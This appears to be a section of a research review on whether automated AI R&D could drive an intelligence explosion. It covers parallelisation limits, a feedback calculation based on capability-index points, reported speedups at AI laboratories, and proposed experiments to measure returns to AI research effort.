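Even with r above 1 and enough compute, a large number of AI researchers may be unable to work productively at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) rejects the idea, implied by a constant parallel penalty, that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. In his counterexample, engineers try to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

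AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell therefore limits useful research effort to the labour available or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Better tools can coordinate more labour, but developing them also takes research.

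Trammell gives no figures, but a small extension of Jones's law can illustrate the effect. Suppose r is 1.6, with λ = 1 and β = 0.63, compute is fixed, and software efficiency is growing 3x a year when AI takes over. The table shows how long a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency takes:

| Rise in the ceiling for each tenfold gain in efficiency | Years if the ceiling binds at once | Years if it starts ten times higher |
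|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6.3x | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 4.3x | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 2.5x | 29 | 4.2 |

In the first row, the ceiling keeps up with AI labour, and the standard result holds. In the second, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. In the third, the ceiling binds immediately and keeps growth at 3x a year, even though r is well above 1. In the fourth, growth slows.

The last column assumes a tenfold head start because, as Trammell concedes, AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. The head start removes most of the delay over this range, so the argument is stronger for later stages of an explosion than for its first few orders of magnitude. Trammell also expects individual AI systems to become more intelligent, which could speed up research without adding researchers, and teams of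 AI systems to become more diverse in how they think.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI effort scales. In a METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. It found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agent's. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. The agent's result comes from a single run, and a stronger model might make more progress before levelling off.

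### A calculation of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling each of these limits separately. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which puts the returns to research effort at 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that adding 6.5 ECI points requires multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's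 research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speedup. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, which means each doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, less than the required doubling.

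Whether the condition is met depends on several assumptions. If software efficiency grows 10x a year, Ho's best guess for all training, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the condition is met. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. The 9% figure is also likely to be too high, because it treats a speedup of people's work as a speedup of all research. If labour has a weight of one third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

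But the 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably grown. If the last four points brought half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, the recent gain would be about 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note about an earlier version of the paper.

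The paper gives enough information for a second estimate, which suggests weaker feedback. If AI's contribution depends on both its capability and the compute used to run it, the gain per point equals the share of R&D spending used to run AI, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. For a gain of 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

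Feedback below the threshold can still speed up software progress considerably. By the same equations, a product of 0.56 eventually makes it more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback, provided that staff and chips keep growing. METR's October finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback that can't sustain itself.

The acceleration could also be temporary. If two processes each use half of a training run's compute and AI can improve only one of them, the run can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process no longer needs any compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures.

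*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model, in which higher output funds more research and progress in one field helps others. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This result doesn't contradict the calculation above, which measures present feedback and leaves out the economic loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that automation could radically accelerate progress, though it calls the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed".

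### What the laboratories report

The most recent evidence comes from AI companies, and outsiders can check little of it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* as reporting that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is evidence about research taste, which the share of code written by Claude doesn't measure, but Anthropic designed and ran it.

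OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures show that AI labour has become a real input to research, but they don't measure how much progress it produces. If spending rose rapidly while progress rose only modestly, that would imply low returns.

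Self-reported speedups also vary between groups. Technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times, compared with the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff. METR's trial with open-source developers showed that people can believe they are working faster when they are working more slowly.

### Observations that would separate the views

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments would now add more than further analysis of existing data. For the feedback calculation, the most useful experiment would randomly assign researchers to AI models of different capability and measure the researchers' output on the same kinds of work. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether the gain per ECI point is approaching 15%.

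A company could measure how well labour and experiment compute substitute for each other by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. If the two inputs have equal weight, a team with ten times the usual labour and a tenth of the usual compute would do about 3.5 times as much effective research as an ordinary team at Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity. It would do the same amount under Cobb-Douglas, and only a tenth as much with an elasticity of zero. The company would also have to test the teams' discoveries in large training runs, because ideas found with little compute might work only in small models.

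Such trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the staff with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but these managers decide how to split real budgets between researchers and compute.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents stop helping would reveal the limit on parallel work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit rises. Keeping the period short would help separate the effects of crowding from those of running out of easy improvements.

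To estimate r better, researchers mainly need companies to publish figures they already have for the training compute of models since 2024 and for R&D spending on staff, experiments and running AI. Data from a period in which staff and compute grew at clearly different rates would be especially informative, because the correlation between the two has made their effects hard to separate.
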